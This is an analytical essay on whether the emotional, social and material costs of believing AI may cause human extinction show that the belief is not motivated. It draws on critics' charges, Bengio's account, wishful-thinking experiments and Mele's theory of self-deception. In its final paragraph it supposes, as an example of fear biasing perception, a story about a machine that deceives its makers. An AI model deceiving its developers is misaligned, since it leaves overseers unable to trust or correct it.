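# The costly-belief reply: whether the costs of AI pessimism show that it is not wishful

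## The charge of motivated pessimism and the reply from cost

AI pessimism is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely, or likely enough to dominate planning, to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term does not cover worries about unemployment, deepfakes or biased algorithms, however strong. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio led the signatories, according to the newsletter Obsolete, and the heads of OpenAI and other leading AI companies followed them. Some pessimists think extinction is the most likely result of building machines far more capable than people. Others think it much less likely but still believe the risk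 should govern what companies and governments do. One employee of a leading AI company estimated the odds of catastrophic harm at more than 10 percent, as Free Press Journal's *Attempted Coup* reported in September 2026.

Critics of AI pessimism dispute it on the merits, and some of them also say people hold it because it brings attention, standing or the company of like-minded people. Pessimists commonly answer that it has brought them dread, mockery and sacrifice, and that nobody would talk themselves into that for pleasure. This is the costly-belief reply, which argues that AI pessimism is unlikely to be motivated because holding it harms the believer so much. The dispute matters mainly to outsiders. Most people cannot assess the technical arguments, so they rely on the fact that some well-informed people are afraid. If those people became afraid for reasons that had little to do with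 evidence, their fear is very weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Insincerity and motivated belief

Critics accuse pessimists of two things, often without distinguishing them. The first is insincerity, which means that pessimists do not believe what they say, or believe it less strongly than they claim. The second is motivated belief, which means that they are sincere but hold their beliefs for the wrong reasons.

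US President Donald Trump made the insincerity charge bluntly in September 2026, when he called the warnings a hoax, as Free Press Journal reported. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, had made it in much more detail in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published in the company's newsletter, The Batch, on October 30, 2024. Ng lists what people stand to gain by spreading fear of AI. Companies that train large models can press governments to burden their competitors, including those that release models openly. Entrepreneurs can excite investors by suggesting that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets companies and legislators present themselves as saving the public. People who sell help with compliance would gain customers from new rules. Someone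 could act on all of these incentives without believing that AI might cause extinction.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a similar case in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), a television interview. The title is his name for AI companies' habit of warning customers that their products may bring devastation. He suggested that such warnings make the technology seem important, help to recruit engineers in San Francisco, and may invite regulation that large companies can bear and small ones cannot. He said the companies spent months predicting the end of white-collar work, backed away from the prediction around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about going public, and then turned to warnings about AI systems that improve themselves. This timing does make the warnings look like marketing. But Newport thought the better explanation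 was that people in Silicon Valley really do talk and think this way, because the companies had frightened the whole country, a strange result for a clever marketing plan.

Some insiders deny the charge of insincerity. Mint's *World is going to be alright* reported that Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers voice it in private but soften it for the press. If he is right, this counts against the critics, because people who feign a fear in public should show less of it in private. But this is one man's account of conversations that others cannot check. Ng's list is also limited, because it shows only that some people could profit from alarm, and it fits company founders much better than an academic with no product to sell.

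None of this refutes the charge of motivated belief. A motivated belief is one that a person forms or keeps partly because it serves something they want, whatever the evidence. Ng turns to this charge in the second half of his letter. He says he has seen people begin with mild remarks about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist over time. He adds that the wish to stay consistent with earlier statements then keeps some of them going. This can happen without anyone lying. Ng gives no cases, and he acknowledges that the motives behind any particular person's actions are hard to guess. For that reason, he writes in The Batch, he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

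Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analytics company Palantir, has shown less restraint. In remarks on Fox News in September 2026, which Townhall (2026) quoted at length, he called the outlook of the AI laboratories "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and said that its followers had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before there was any AI to speak of. The closest he comes to an argument is the point about dates. If people held the belief before the systems existed, the systems cannot have persuaded them. But they may have reasoned from general considerations about what very capable machines would do, as people reasoned about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. The early date therefore rules out one kind of evidence but does not show what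 their motive was. The argument also does not apply to anyone who became a pessimist recently because of what the new systems could do.

Sankar has also made the insincerity charge. Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a 'Fundraising Shtick'* describes an earlier interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, in which Sankar said that Silicon Valley's predictions of mass unemployment were a way of raising money. That remark applies to AI pessimism only by extension. He also said that secular people there were using the hope of human-level AI to fill a "God-shaped hole". It is hard to level both accusations at the same person, because the second requires sincere belief and the first does not. They could both be true of an industry that contains salesmen and believers, but then the critic should say which pessimists are which.

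A more generous critic accepts that the experts are honest but finds their view unreasonable, and asks how so many intelligent people came to hold it. One suggestion is that people tend to be gloomy about society's future even when they are hopeful about their own lives, that they distrust what is new, and that clever people are especially good at building arguments around a feeling they already have. Part of this explanation doesn't involve motive. A person who overestimates the danger of every unfamiliar technology is biased, but the bias may serve no want, just as misjudging distances in fog doesn't. The costly-belief reply answers the charge that pessimists get something out of their belief, so even strong evidence that pessimism is costly would not rule out this kind of error.

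People who accuse pessimists of having a motive can easily be accused of one themselves. Douthat told Sankar that he had an interest in convincing himself that the moral stakes of his work would always be limited. Sankar's employer, Palantir, sells software to armies and immigration authorities. Ng tells his readers that he strongly favours open-source AI, which some of the proposed safety rules would restrict.

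### Sincerity, motive and truth

Whether the believer is sincere, whether the belief is motivated, and whether it is true are three separate questions. Evidence that people believe what they say need not be evidence that they are right, and much of the quarrel over AI pessimism comes from treating it as if it were.

An anecdote of Sankar's illustrates the difference, although he told it for another purpose. In October 2026 he said on CBS that many AI researchers had taken up smoking to show their colleagues how firmly they expected AI to cure cancer. International Business Times' *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking* pointed out that he named nobody and offered no evidence, and the story may well have started as a joke. But if a researcher did start smoking for that reason, it would be good evidence that he expected a cure and no evidence that one was coming.

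The motive for a belief also doesn't determine whether it is true. A man who wants his rival to be a thief may believe it without evidence and still be right. A researcher with no stake in the matter can weigh everything fairly and get it wrong. Proof that every pessimist believed out of vanity would therefore not change how dangerous AI is. It would only remove one reason for taking the danger seriously, which is that informed people do. Other considerations bear on the danger directly, and their strength doesn't depend on who raises them. *Against AI As An Existential Risk* (Birnbaum 2024) collects objections to pessimism that include the difficulty of finding past events to compare AI with, and the disagreement among subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events).

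The costly-belief reply responds to the charge that AI pessimism is motivated. Its defenders sometimes also use it to show that pessimists are sincere, and it has some force there, but nobody should use it to show that they are right.

### The reply in pessimists' own words

Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible, has given one of the fullest accounts of pessimism as an unwanted conclusion. His essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, August 12, 2023) describes how he changed his mind. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues for taking the loss of control over AI seriously, before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument but still felt good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022,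 he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two its performance had impressed him, and he came to think that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, rather than the decades to centuries he had previously expected.

Accepting the new view meant asking whether his life's work had been harmful, which Bengio calls painful in the essay. "Human nature will lead us towards brushing aside these thoughts," he writes, or towards reassuring arguments. He thinks of his grandchild, then 20 months old, and admits that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away himself. He sets out the arguments in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He told TIME that accepting the new view was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

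This is good evidence about what Bengio wanted. His career and sense of his own worth depended on AI being beneficial, so he had at least one strong motive to avoid the conclusion he reached, and he can name the events that changed his mind. It is weaker evidence about what else may have influenced him. People usually know what they would like to be true better than they know why they came to believe something, and a wish for the respect of new colleagues would be hard to notice in oneself. Bengio himself says that cognitive biases most likely still affect his thinking. He asks people on both sides to look at the emotions behind their certainty, and he considers confident predictions of doom incompatible with an open mind.

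Other pessimists admit that they feel loyal to a group that shares their belief, and that they want to be proved right once they have staked their reputations on it. But they argue that they have stronger motives to believe that AI is safe. Most pessimists, they point out, like technology, and many of them think that safe and very capable AI would quickly make the world far better and might save them and the people they love from disease and even death. Anyone with such hopes is always tempted to overrate arguments that AI is safe, because accepting one would let them stop objecting and start building.

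This version is more modest than a claim to be free of bias, and more plausible. But it depends on a comparison that nobody knows how to measure. The hope of a cure for ageing is enormous but remote, while the good opinion of one's friends is a small thing felt every day, and it is not obvious which does more to shape a belief. Even if the balance favours optimism across pessimists as a group, it may favour pessimism for someone who cares little about the future and a good deal about his friends.

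### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reply runs as follows.

1. A motivated belief serves some want of the person who holds it.
2. AI pessimism brings its holders distress, ridicule and loss.
3. Motive does not lead people to beliefs that cost them more than they give.
4. So AI pessimism is probably not motivated.

Step 1 is true by definition, but the word "want" covers two different cases. Wishful thinking is the kind of motivated belief in which a person believes something because they want it to be true. Hardly any pessimist wants humanity to die out, so for nearly all of them AI pessimism is an unwelcome belief, meaning one they want to be false, and the charge of wishful thinking fails. Ng's charge is different, because someone who believes for the sake of praise or company gets what they want from holding the belief, whether or not AI ever harms anyone. The philosopher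 Alfred Mele uses the term "twisted self-deception" for unwelcome and unwarranted beliefs that motive or emotion produces. A pessimist who argues "I wish it were false, so I cannot be believing it out of motive" has answered the charge of wishful thinking but not Ng's.

The costs in step 2 are emotional (distress), social (lost standing or relationships) and material (lost money, career or time). Dread comes with the belief, even for someone who never mentions it, but a person who only pretends to believe escapes it. Ridicule and lost income come from speaking or acting, so a pretender may suffer them too. Distress, where it is real, therefore counts against insincerity in a way that ridicule alone does not, though it is also the cost that outsiders find hardest to verify.

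Between steps 2 and 3 there is a gap. Step 2 is about what pessimism costs, and step 3 is about whether it costs more than it gives. The relevant quantity is net cost: what a belief costs its holder, less what it gives and less what abandoning it would cost. If C stands for the costs, G for the gains and A for the price of giving the belief up, then

net cost = C − G − A.

A researcher who leaves a well-paid job because of her pessimism bears a large cost (C). But she may also have gained close friends and a sense of purpose among people who share her view (G), and she would lose many of those friends if she recanted (A). Her net cost could therefore be negative even though her sacrifice was real. To reach step 4, a pessimist has to show that C exceeds G and A together, and a list of hardships shows only that C is above zero. An unforeseen cost also cannot have discouraged a person from forming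 the belief, though it may give them a reason to drop it later.

The word "probably" in step 4 also needs care. Step 3 can only describe a tendency, since people do sometimes talk themselves into things that hurt them. It means that beliefs with a high net cost are rarer among motivated beliefs than among unmotivated ones, and the strength of the reply depends on how much rarer. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a given pessimist's belief is motivated. If a high net cost is one third as common among motivated beliefs as among unmotivated ones, learning that the belief has such a cost should lower the observer's estimate to 25 percent. If it is equally common among both, the estimate should not change. These figures are only an illustration, but a defender of the reply has to find out the real difference in frequency, which is a psychological question that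 testimony about suffering cannot settle. Bengio's remark that human nature leads people to brush frightening thoughts aside is a psychological claim of this kind, and his evidence for it is that he did so himself for years.

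## Whether people avoid believing what frightens them

Psychologists can test Bengio's claim that people brush frightening thoughts aside by mildly frightening volunteers and measuring what they then believe. The third step of the costly-belief reply depends on how strong this tendency is. If people strongly resist believing what they dread, then someone who expects a catastrophe probably has a good reason to, such as evidence. If the resistance is weak, a modest reward for believing in the catastrophe could outweigh it.

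### Experiments with shocks and losses

The best evidence that people avoid frightening beliefs comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 people in total. In the first, experimenters at a laboratory in Amsterdam wired the wrists of 60 people to a device that gave brief electric shocks. They set the shocks to a strength that each person rated between 7 and 9 on a pain scale of 0 to 10.

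Each person then went through 216 trials. In each trial, a striped patch tilted to the left or right flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds. Participants knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous. They pressed a key to say which way the patch had tilted, stated their confidence from 50 percent (a guess) to 100 percent, and waited for up to eight seconds. If the patch had tilted the dangerous way, they had a one in three chance of a shock during the wait; otherwise, no shock came. Their answers didn't affect the chance of a shock, so the best strategy was to report what they saw as accurately as they could.

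The experimenters also paid people to state their confidence honestly. A computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If a participant's stated confidence was at least that high, she won a prize (€1 in some trials, €20 in others) when her answer was right. If her confidence was lower, she instead got a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning the same prize. If she was really 70 percent sure, her best choice was to say 70. If she claimed 90 and the computer drew 80, she kept a 70 percent bet when she could have had an 80 percent ticket. If she claimed 55 and it drew 60, she gave up her 70 percent bet for a 60 percent ticket.

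Someone who wants to feel less afraid should lean towards seeing the safe tilt, and so judge safe patches more accurately than dangerous ones. The researchers measured wishful thinking as the difference between these two accuracy rates. In the first experiment, the difference was about 4 percentage points overall and about 8 on the hardest patches. Stated confidence showed a bias of similar size. The later experiments took place online and used losses of money instead of shocks.

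| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Threat | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Whether eight patches came from a left-leaning or right-leaning set | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50, or failing to gain it | About 14 for losses; about 5 the other way for gains |

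Across the first four experiments, people were right about safe patterns 78.1 percent of the time and about dangerous ones 69.8 percent, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The researchers checked two other explanations. One was that some people thought their answers caused the losses, but those who understood that their answers did not were about as biased as the rest. The other was that the threat confused people. But when the researchers removed it, accuracy was between the rates for safe and dangerous patterns, as one would expect if the threat had been biasing people towards judging patterns safe.

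The bias is real, but the gap in accuracy makes it look larger than it is, because leaning towards the safe answer raises accuracy on safe patterns and also lowers it on dangerous ones. If half the patterns were dangerous, the averages imply that people gave the safe answer about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 for unbiased people. In the first experiment, people put the chance that they had seen a dangerous patch at 48.6 percent on average, and the true rate was 50 percent.

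Greater fear also did not clearly increase the bias. When the possible loss rose fiftyfold, from £0.10 to £5, people said they were more anxious (4.15 on a five-point scale, up from 3.39), but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This weakens the argument that people must resist believing in extinction far more than they resist believing in a shock, because extinction is far worse.

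Material costs deterred people even less. Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct answer as much as 200-fold. People took longer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments they were just as biased as before. In the fourth, a bigger bonus reduced the bias only among people who counted at least some of the dots. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed no significant bias. So people can keep a comforting belief that loses them money, unless the money prompts them to get better evidence. These results don't support a pessimist's claim that he would never have talked himself into a belief that damaged his career.

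Ambiguity increased the bias in all four of these experiments. That favours the costly-belief reply, since evidence about future AI is very ambiguous. But when evidence is ambiguous, other motives could also bias people's beliefs, including the wish for praise that Ng describes.

Pessimists also argue that their hopes for what safe AI could do tempt them towards optimism, and the fifth experiment bears on this. Half the participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a bad pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever a good one did, so both groups could expect to end up with £8. The first group leaned towards the answer they wanted, but the second leaned slightly away from it. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people in the second group were hedging, so that if they missed the gain they would still earn something for a correct answer. In this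 experiment, only the threat of loss made people wishful. If this holds for AI, dread would tempt a researcher to think it safe, but the prospect of curing diseases might not.

### Avoiding the subject

People can also escape a frightening belief by never looking into the question. Engelmann and colleagues cite several studies of people at risk of serious illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, who avoid medical tests and stay optimistic about their health. But the researchers caution that such studies cannot show whether people became optimistic to feel less anxious, because nobody has varied their motives experimentally. And someone who refuses a test may still suspect the worst. Bengio's years of avoiding the question were closer to refusing a test than to wishful thinking.

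Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that most of the public reacts to warnings of extinction in this way. They want people to demand regulation of AI, and they think messages about everyone dying are a poor way to get them to do so. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people so anxious that they dismiss the reminders and defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, the ones about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and the ones about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

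This is weak evidence that dread prevents belief. The same authors offer two other reasons why such messages fail: people underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Either could explain the result without fear of death. The test was also about which messages might move people to act, and someone can believe a warning without acting on it. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so most people are evidently not too frightened to consider the possibility. They also cite research finding that the public considers catastrophe unlikely, but that may be because people have heard no convincing argument to the contrary.

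Terror management theory doesn't clearly support the costly-belief reply either. It holds that reminders of death make people cling to the worldview they already have. If so, such reminders should make a committed pessimist cling to pessimism, and only people who are not yet pessimists should resist it.

Trippenbach and colleagues add in a footnote that the AI safety community (the researchers and campaigners who work on preventing such catastrophes) seems unusually able to face reminders of death and still function. Pessimists could take this as a sign that they looked at evidence others avoided. But it could also mean that thinking about extinction upsets them less than most people. In that case, their pessimism is less distressing to them than outsiders imagine, which weakens the costly-belief reply. Engelmann and colleagues found lasting differences of roughly this kind. Most of their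 participants leaned towards the safe answer, but some leaned towards the dangerous one, and people tended to lean the same way in both halves of the trials. Pessimists are a small, self-selected group, so an average taken over ordinary volunteers may describe them badly.

### Whether wanting something makes it seem likely

Supporters of a candidate usually expect that candidate to win. In 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the American presidency, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But this does not show that hope shaped their expectations, because people may also come to favour a candidate who seems likely to win. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) therefore reviewed only experiments where the researchers varied how much people wanted an outcome that nobody could influence.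 They found just 17 reports that qualified.

Many of these studies used a card game that a researcher named Marks devised for children in 1951. The children knew what proportion of each pack were picture cards and were asked whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Adults showed the same effect, but more weakly. Across 12 samples and 841 people, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they did not, about the same as a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share of people predicting it.

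However, the effect almost disappeared in games of chance when researchers asked how likely the outcome was. Krizan and Windschitl combined nine samples in which people stated a probability or a level of confidence. The average effect was 0.01, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small, and half of the individual results were in the direction of pessimism. The average was 0.20 in more realistic settings, such as quizzes and darts matches between teams, but this came from only five samples.

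One explanation is that people who have to guess choose the outcome they want, without thinking it any more probable. Five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) support this account. AI pessimism is a belief about how likely a catastrophe is, so the most relevant experiments are those that asked people for probabilities. These found much less wishful thinking than those that asked for a guess.

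Engelmann and colleagues did find a bias in stated confidence, and they attribute the earlier failures to laboratory studies having almost always offered gains. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Marks's game had losing packs as well as winning ones, though the players lost only points. The card players also knew the exact proportions in each pack, which gave them the probability directly. People who had glimpsed a blurred patch for a fraction of a second had no such figure, and neither does anyone who estimates the danger from AI.

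The dispute has continued outside the laboratory. Massey (2011) wrote that the idea of preferences directly influencing beliefs had become somewhat controversial, and tested it with colleagues on football fans. In the findings that MindBlog (2011) quoted, fans thought the results they wanted were more likely, and they were as optimistic after four months of seeing how their predictions turned out as after four weeks. Four separate tests linked this optimism to what they wanted. *Predicting World Cup Results* is harder to interpret. When the researchers promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won, people rated that team's chances higher. But they also did so when the researchers only drew attention to a team and offered no money. If attention alone can raise an estimate, then thinking about extinction every day might make it seem more likely, even to someone who hates the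 idea.

Krizan and Windschitl point out that people have a reason to keep their wishes from swaying their predictions when they expect events to prove them right or wrong. People forecasting human extinction have little reason of this kind, because nobody would be left to credit them if they were right, and if they were wrong they could often say that the catastrophe is still to come. Krizan and Windschitl also describe several ways in which caring about an outcome could make people more pessimistic about it, such as by making bad news affect them more or leading them to keep imagining the worst, but they offer these mainly as ideas to test.

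Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that people overestimate the likelihood of events they have a stake in, whether they want those events or fear them. He proposed that having a stake in an event arouses people, and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. Four studies, the last of them with soccer fans, supported the idea that people judge both wanted and unwanted events more likely than comparable neutral ones. If he were right, people would be more inclined to believe what they dread, which is the opposite of what the costly-belief reply assumes. But the finding has not held up well, and a critic of AI pessimism should not rely much on it. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that de Molière and Harris repeated the work in 2016, failed to obtain the effect, and found that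 the combined data favoured there being none.

The severity of an outcome could also raise an estimate by making people cautious. An engineer who would rather close a sound bridge than open a weak one has a reason to err on the high side when estimating the chance of collapse. Similarly, a pessimist who thinks extinction unlikely but plans around it for long enough may begin to expect it. Dread would not prevent this, because it is the reason for the caution.

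### How common belief in the end of the world is

Many people believe that the world may end soon, which we would not expect if dread were a powerful deterrent to belief. Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan surveyed more than 1,400 American adults for a paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Nearly one in three thought the world could end within their lifetime, according to *The Apocalypse Gap* (2026), a therapist's account of the research from Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy.

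That figure needs careful interpretation, because saying that the world could end is a much weaker claim than saying that it probably will. Ticking a box in a survey also takes almost no effort, and a person can agree with a terrible statement without feeling afraid. Most importantly, some people do not find the prospect terrible. The researchers used a scale that directly measures whether a person sees the end as tragic or meaningful, as well as how near they think it is, whether they think people or God will bring it about, and how much they think anyone can do to change it. A believer who expects divine judgment followed by eternal life may well look forward to the end.

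So the survey shows that a belief which sounds unbearable to one person can be quite bearable to another, not that a third of Americans have overcome their dread. The content of a belief is a poor guide to how distressing it is to hold. The belief of a secular pessimist who expects AI to kill everyone and sees no consolation in it is much more plausibly unwelcome than that of a believer who awaits salvation. But in Dashnaw's account, people who thought that humans would cause the end were more willing to support efforts to prevent it. This may make the pessimist's belief easier to live with, because trying to prevent a disaster gives people something to do about their fear.

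### What carries over to a belief about extinction

Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether wishful thinking would shrink if people could pay to avert the harm, and whether it depends on how long they have to wait. Both questions matter for AI, because participants in the shock experiment could only wait a few seconds for the shock, whereas an AI pessimist can change jobs, campaign or do research, and may live with the belief for decades. A longer wait means more dread in total, but people also get used to things. The bias in the shock experiment was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, which hints that participants got used to the threat, although the difference was not statistically significant. In one of the experiments with money, the bias grew over time.

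The experiments also lacked almost everything that might make a frightening belief attractive. Participants gained no friends, reputation or sense of purpose by reporting the dangerous pattern, and would have lost none by changing their minds, so G and A in the formula for net cost were both close to zero. The experiments therefore support a limited version of the premise, which is that people lean away from a frightening conclusion when the evidence is unclear and nothing else is at stake. They did not test how people respond when colleagues they admire hold that conclusion.

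Even with no opposing bias, this one made reports of danger only slightly more reliable than reports of safety. If half the patterns were dangerous, the averages from the first four experiments imply that people who reported a dangerous pattern were right about 76 percent of the time (69.8 ÷ [69.8 + 21.9]), and people who reported a safe one were right about 72 percent of the time (78.1 ÷ [78.1 + 30.2]). This four-point difference is not an estimate for AI, because the bias in the same experiments ranged from weak to strong depending on the task.

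The premise therefore retains some support, though more for some pessimists than for others. It helps most where a person had little to gain from the belief when he formed it, because he then had few motives for believing it that could compete with his dread. Bengio was arguably in that position in early 2023, when the conclusion threatened the worth of his life's work. The premise helps much less with someone who became a pessimist among friends who already were, since the wish to agree with them would have competed with a mild reluctance to feel afraid.

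## Unwelcome beliefs that are still motivated

A man may hate the thought that his wife is having an affair and still believe it, on evidence that would persuade hardly anyone else. This jealous husband is Alfred Mele's standard example of twisted self-deception. In *Self-Deception and Delusions*, Mele (2006) contrasts him with parents who believe, because they want it to be true, that their children are not using drugs. Mele thinks motives bias both beliefs, although only the parents welcome theirs.

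The example shows that a belief can be motivated even when the believer wishes it were false, contrary to an inference that pessimists often rely on. The husband could sincerely say, as Bengio does, that he would like someone to convince him there was nothing to worry about. His wish rules out wishful thinking, but he might still have other motives that holding the belief satisfies.

The husband can deceive himself without intending to. Mele argues that in ordinary self-deception, a motive affects which evidence a person notices, how he reads it and when he stops looking, and he may sincerely regard the result as careful reasoning. Mele rejects the traditional model of these cases, which treats self-deception like lying to another person and would require the husband to know that his wife is faithful while persuading himself that she isn't. So a pessimist can't rule out a motive by recalling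 that he never tried to frighten himself.

Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, points out that nobody can, by definition, be self-deceived in believing something true. Critics who call pessimists self-deceived in this strict sense therefore assume that the pessimists are wrong about AI. It is safer to ask whether AI pessimism is unwarranted, and whether motive or emotion produced it. Mele stipulates that the evidence is thin in the husband's case, whereas the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether the evidence is thin.

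### Vigilance and relief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out the main explanations philosophers have given for the husband's belief. David Pears proposed that suspicion is useful to the husband, who wants to keep his wife, because it makes him watch for rivals and try to drive them off.

An AI pessimist may want humanity to survive just as strongly, and believing in the danger may keep him working when he would otherwise switch to something easier. This explanation fits campaigners and safety researchers fairly well, but less well the more certain they are of disaster. Someone who puts the odds at 10 percent has good reason to stay alert, but at 99 percent alertness could prevent little, so a desire for vigilance should have led him to a lower figure. The husband can also act on his suspicion, by talking to his wife or coming home early, while most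 people who come to fear AI can do almost nothing about it.

Annette Barnes held that unwelcome motivated beliefs reduce anxiety. Suppose a woman leaves for work worried that her house will burn down, and comes to believe that she left a burner on. The belief is unpleasant, but because of it she goes back and makes sure the stove is off, which ends the worry. Over the whole morning, she may suffer less than if she had told herself that the house was probably fine.

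No comparable check ends worry about AI. A pessimist can try out a new model, but if it behaves well he learns only that this model has not done anything terrible so far. The catastrophe he expects may come from systems that nobody has built yet. Valentine, who writes on LessWrong, a forum where many AI pessimists discuss their views, proposed something like a check in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. Valentine suggested that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did when the post was written, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom, but did not know how to define "much as it did" precisely. A reader objected that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 should not surprise those people.

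People who can't agree on what would settle a worry won't get the relief that Barnes describes, but they may get a weaker kind from acting on the worry. A pessimist who spends an evening writing to legislators may sleep better for it, though the relief will probably be temporary. He will probably not end up less anxious than if he had never come to believe in the danger.

### The mistake one fears more

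Mele doubts that every unwelcome belief needs a hidden benefit of this sort. His own explanation, adapted from the psychologists Friedrich, Trope and Liberman, is that people testing a hypothesis try above all to avoid costly mistakes. The cost of a mistake is the harm a person could reasonably expect from a false belief, including any gains he would miss. The more a person fears believing something falsely, the more confident he has to be before he believes it.

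Suppose the husband will settle on "she is having an affair" once he is 60 percent confident of it, but on "she is faithful" only at 95 percent. A few late evenings at her office bring him to 60 percent, and he stops looking. If he had become 60 percent confident that she was faithful, he would have kept checking, which would have given him more chances to find something suspicious. His fear of missing an affair also makes him look mainly for signs of one and read neutral events as signs. He can do all this without calculation if he finds wrongly trusting her worse than wrongly suspecting her, perhaps because he can't protect his marriage from a rival he doesn't know about, or because he dreads looking foolish.

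The same explanation covers the stove, since wrongly believing that the burner is on leads only to a wasted trip. It also explains why people with the same hopes can reach different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and hopes that its producer doesn't exploit farmers. Ordinarily he needs a lot of evidence before he will believe that it does. If he works for an organisation that promotes fair trade, he would lose credibility by eating chocolate produced through exploitation, so he becomes more sensitive to evidence of it, although he still hopes there is none. A researcher whose job is to spot dangers from AI is in a similar position. Missing a real danger could disgrace her, while her colleagues would probably forgive a false alarm. An engineer who builds the systems has more to lose from a false alarm.

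This is the most plausible explanation for some pessimists, but it doesn't fit all of them. If the husband wrongly trusts his wife, he may lose a marriage that he could have saved. But an accountant with no connection to AI would die in a catastrophe whatever he believed, so wrongly thinking AI safe does him very little harm, whereas wrongly expecting a catastrophe could give him years of dread. On Mele's account, we should therefore expect him to lean towards believing that AI is safe. Someone like Bengio, who has real influence and would feel responsible, has more reason to fear wrongly believing this.

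People can also reasonably let the worse mistake count for more when deciding what to do. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and thinks this risk should govern policy may have read the evidence fairly and then considered the stakes. Mele's mechanism makes him biased only if the stakes also affect how he reads the evidence, so that he puts the chance at 30 percent when a fair reading would have given 5. Observers who see only that he is alarmed cannot tell whether the stakes affected his estimate.

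Even so, Mele's account shows a flaw in the third step of the costly-belief reply, which assumes that motive steers people away from beliefs that do them much more harm than good. The husband compares two possible mistakes. He may suffer greatly for his suspicion and get nothing pleasant in return, yet fear may still have produced it, because he fears the opposite mistake more. A defender of the reply could count the avoided mistake as a gain. But then working out whether a pessimist's belief harms him on balance would require asking how bad he thinks it would be to overlook a real danger, as well as counting his hardships.

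### Wanting to believe without wanting it true

Dana Nelkin distinguishes between wanting something to be true and wanting to believe it. The woman who goes back to her kitchen may want to believe that the burner is on, because the belief makes her check, but she doesn't want it to be on. Nelkin thinks a desire to believe lies behind all self-deception. On her view, the parents who trust their children and the jealous husband both want to believe what they do, but only the parents also want it to be true.

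Her distinction is the natural way to state Ng's charge that praise draws people into pessimism. It also applies to a case more like the stove example. If enough people believe that AI may kill everyone, governments may prevent it, so a person might want people, himself included, to believe it so that it doesn't happen. That makes more sense for a whole population than for an individual, because one more believer hardly changes what governments do, whereas the belief of the woman in the stove example is enough to send her home.

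Mele finds Nelkin's account too narrow, because other motives could have the same effect. The husband might want not to be wrong in trusting his wife. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti objects that Nelkin's account makes people nearly incoherent, since they would want to believe something whether or not it was true. This objection has some force in the husband's case, where it is hard to see why believing would attract him, but less where a belief brings some benefit. We can understand an atheist who tries to believe in God because it seems the best bet, and we can just as easily understand someone who wants to share the convictions of people they admire.

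### Fear without a motive

In the cases so far, the believer had something to gain or a mistake to avoid, but emotion might also bias people independently of what they want. Mele imagines that Art is angry with Bob over a recent slight. Because he is angry, it occurs to Art that Bob is behaving badly again, and he more readily notices anything that supports this idea. Mele leaves open whether a desire must also be involved. Fear could affect a pessimist in the same way. If a vivid story about a machine that deceives its makers frightens him, he may see deception in a chatbot's ordinary mistake.

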